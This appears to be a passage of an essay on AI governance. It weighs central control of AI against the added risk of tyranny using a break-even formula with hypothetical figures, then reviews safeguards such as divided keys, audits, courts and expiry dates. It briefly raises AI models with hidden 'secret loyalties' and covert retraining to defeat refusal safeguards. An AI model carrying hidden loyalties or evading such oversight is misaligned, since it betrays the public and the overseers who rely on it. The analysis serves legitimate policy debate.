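A short formula shows which estimates matter most in this dispute. Let p₀ be the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period without central control, and p₁ the chance with it. Let t be the amount by which central control raises the chance of tyranny, and h the harm of tyranny compared with the catastrophe, where 1 means that they are equally bad. Central control does more good than harm if

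p₀ − p₁ > t × h

so it breaks even when t = (p₀ − p₁) / h.

The numbers from here on are hypothetical. Suppose central control cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 percent, and any resulting tyranny would be permanent and as bad as the catastrophe. Then h is 1, and central control is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 6 percentage points.

People who think a tyranny would eventually fall can accept a larger risk of one. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of ending each year. The chance that it ends within a century is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. If a tyranny that ends within a century does a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe, and one that lasts longer does just as much, then

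h = 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.1 ≈ 0.22

and the break-even point rises to about 27 percentage points.

That rate assumes a dictatorship like past ones. Army officers overthrew Portugal's in 1974, and foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. A world authority would have no foreign rivals, and AI enforcers might not rebel. If such a tyranny had a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, about 10 percent of them would end within a century, h would be about 0.91, and the break-even point would drop to under 7 points.

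| Assumptions | p₀ | p₁ | h | Break-even rise in the chance of tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny is permanent | 10% | 4% | 1 | 6 points |
| Tyranny ends as past dictatorships did | 10% | 4% | 0.22 | 27 points |
| AI makes tyranny much harder to end | 10% | 4% | 0.91 | 7 points |
| Tyranny is permanent, and distributed defense works well | 6% | 4% | 1 | 2 points |
| Tyranny ends as past dictatorships did, and distributed defense works well | 6% | 4% | 0.22 | 9 points |

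Central control deserves credit only for preventing catastrophes that other defenses would not have prevented, as the last two rows illustrate. If filters, secure software and quick responses alone cut the risk from 10 to 6 percent, the case for a controller is much weaker.

Central control is also less useful if it is incomplete. If rogue AI could still come from hidden clusters or stolen weights, p₁ might be 8 percent instead of 4, and the break-even point for a permanent tyranny would again be 2 points. However, t is only the added risk of tyranny. If there were a 5 percent chance of tyranny from markets or coups even without central control, a break-even point of 6 points would allow a total risk of 11 percent under central control.

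The result also depends on what "catastrophe" means. Humanity might recover from what Bostrom counts as devastation, so someone could reasonably think a permanent tyranny twice as bad, which would halve the break-even point from 6 to 3. Compared with extinction, most people would probably give tyranny an h below 1. But Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent blighting of humanity's future as well as extinction, so he might give a tyranny that never ended an h close to 1.

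Narayanan and Kapoor object to this whole method. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but nobody has comparable data or a precise model for AI catastrophe, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The formula is very sensitive to these estimates. If central control always removed 60 percent of the danger and h were 1, a person who put p₀ at 1 percent would accept at most 0.6 percentage points of added tyranny risk, while a person who put it at 50 percent would accept up to 30.

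They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of breaking this principle. This objection is hard to answer in the case of a permanent world authority, but it is weaker against a short emergency order, which a court can review once the facts are known.

### Safeguards and how they fail

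The break-even point is easier to meet if the authority's design lowers t. The most common proposal is to divide control among rivals, as in plans for chips that obey a rule only after several governments approve it. Suppose three states hold keys, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of wanting to abuse them. If the authority can act only when all three agree, the chance of abuse is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. But if each state also has a 20 percent chance of blocking a justified action, at least one of them blocks it 49 percent of the time. If any two of the three can decide, the chance of abuse and the chance of a blocked action are each about 10 percent.

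The assumption that the key holders would act independently is weak. The United States and China distrust each other, but they might readily agree to keep everyone else from building advanced AI. Dividing the keys protects the holders from one another much better than it protects countries without a key.

A narrow mandate would limit the authority to a short list of dangers. Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to suppress actions that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, and to settle disputes between states that could end in devastation. Mandates can widen, as Singapore's did for its contact-tracing data, and better algorithms would push an AI authority to inspect ever smaller clusters. Setting a permanent minimum size for the clusters it may inspect would prevent that expansion, but the controls would become less effective each year.

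Expiry dates make legislators decide again whether a power is necessary, though they may keep renewing it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records, to expire at the end of 2005. Congress then renewed it several times, and it did not lapse for good until March 2020. An expiry date can also end a power too soon. If a treaty expires while the danger is still growing, people running a hidden project need only wait for it to end.

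Regular public audits would help outsiders discover abuse if the auditors can see the relevant evidence. The National Security Agency used Section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Auditors of an AI authority would also have to check its models for secret loyalties, and nobody can yet read a model's weights reliably enough to rule those out. Publishing full details of the monitoring would show cheats how to avoid it.

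Courts can stop an abuse if somebody is able to bring a case. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret court that oversees American intelligence surveillance refused about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. Refusals were rare partly because the government often revised weak requests, but the court also normally heard only the government's side. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled the phone records program unlawful, after the leak gave people grounds to sue.

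International courts are weaker. When the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in 1986 over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, the United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A court supervising an American and Chinese authority over AI would probably be in the same position.

Narayanan and Kapoor would have several competing regulators instead of a single authority. If one were captured, the others could keep working and expose it. This arrangement is closer to distributed defense than to centralized control. It also lets companies move to whichever regulator is most lenient. A shared minimum standard would limit that, but somebody would have to enforce it.

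All these safeguards depend on people outside the authority who can refuse, sue or leak. Davidson and colleagues would also have developers build models that refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including heads of state and the developers' own executives, and test the models for hidden loyalties. Such models could replace part of the check that soldiers provided when they disobeyed orders. That check would last only as long as nobody could secretly retrain the models, so control over retraining them would need to be divided in the same way as control over switching them off.
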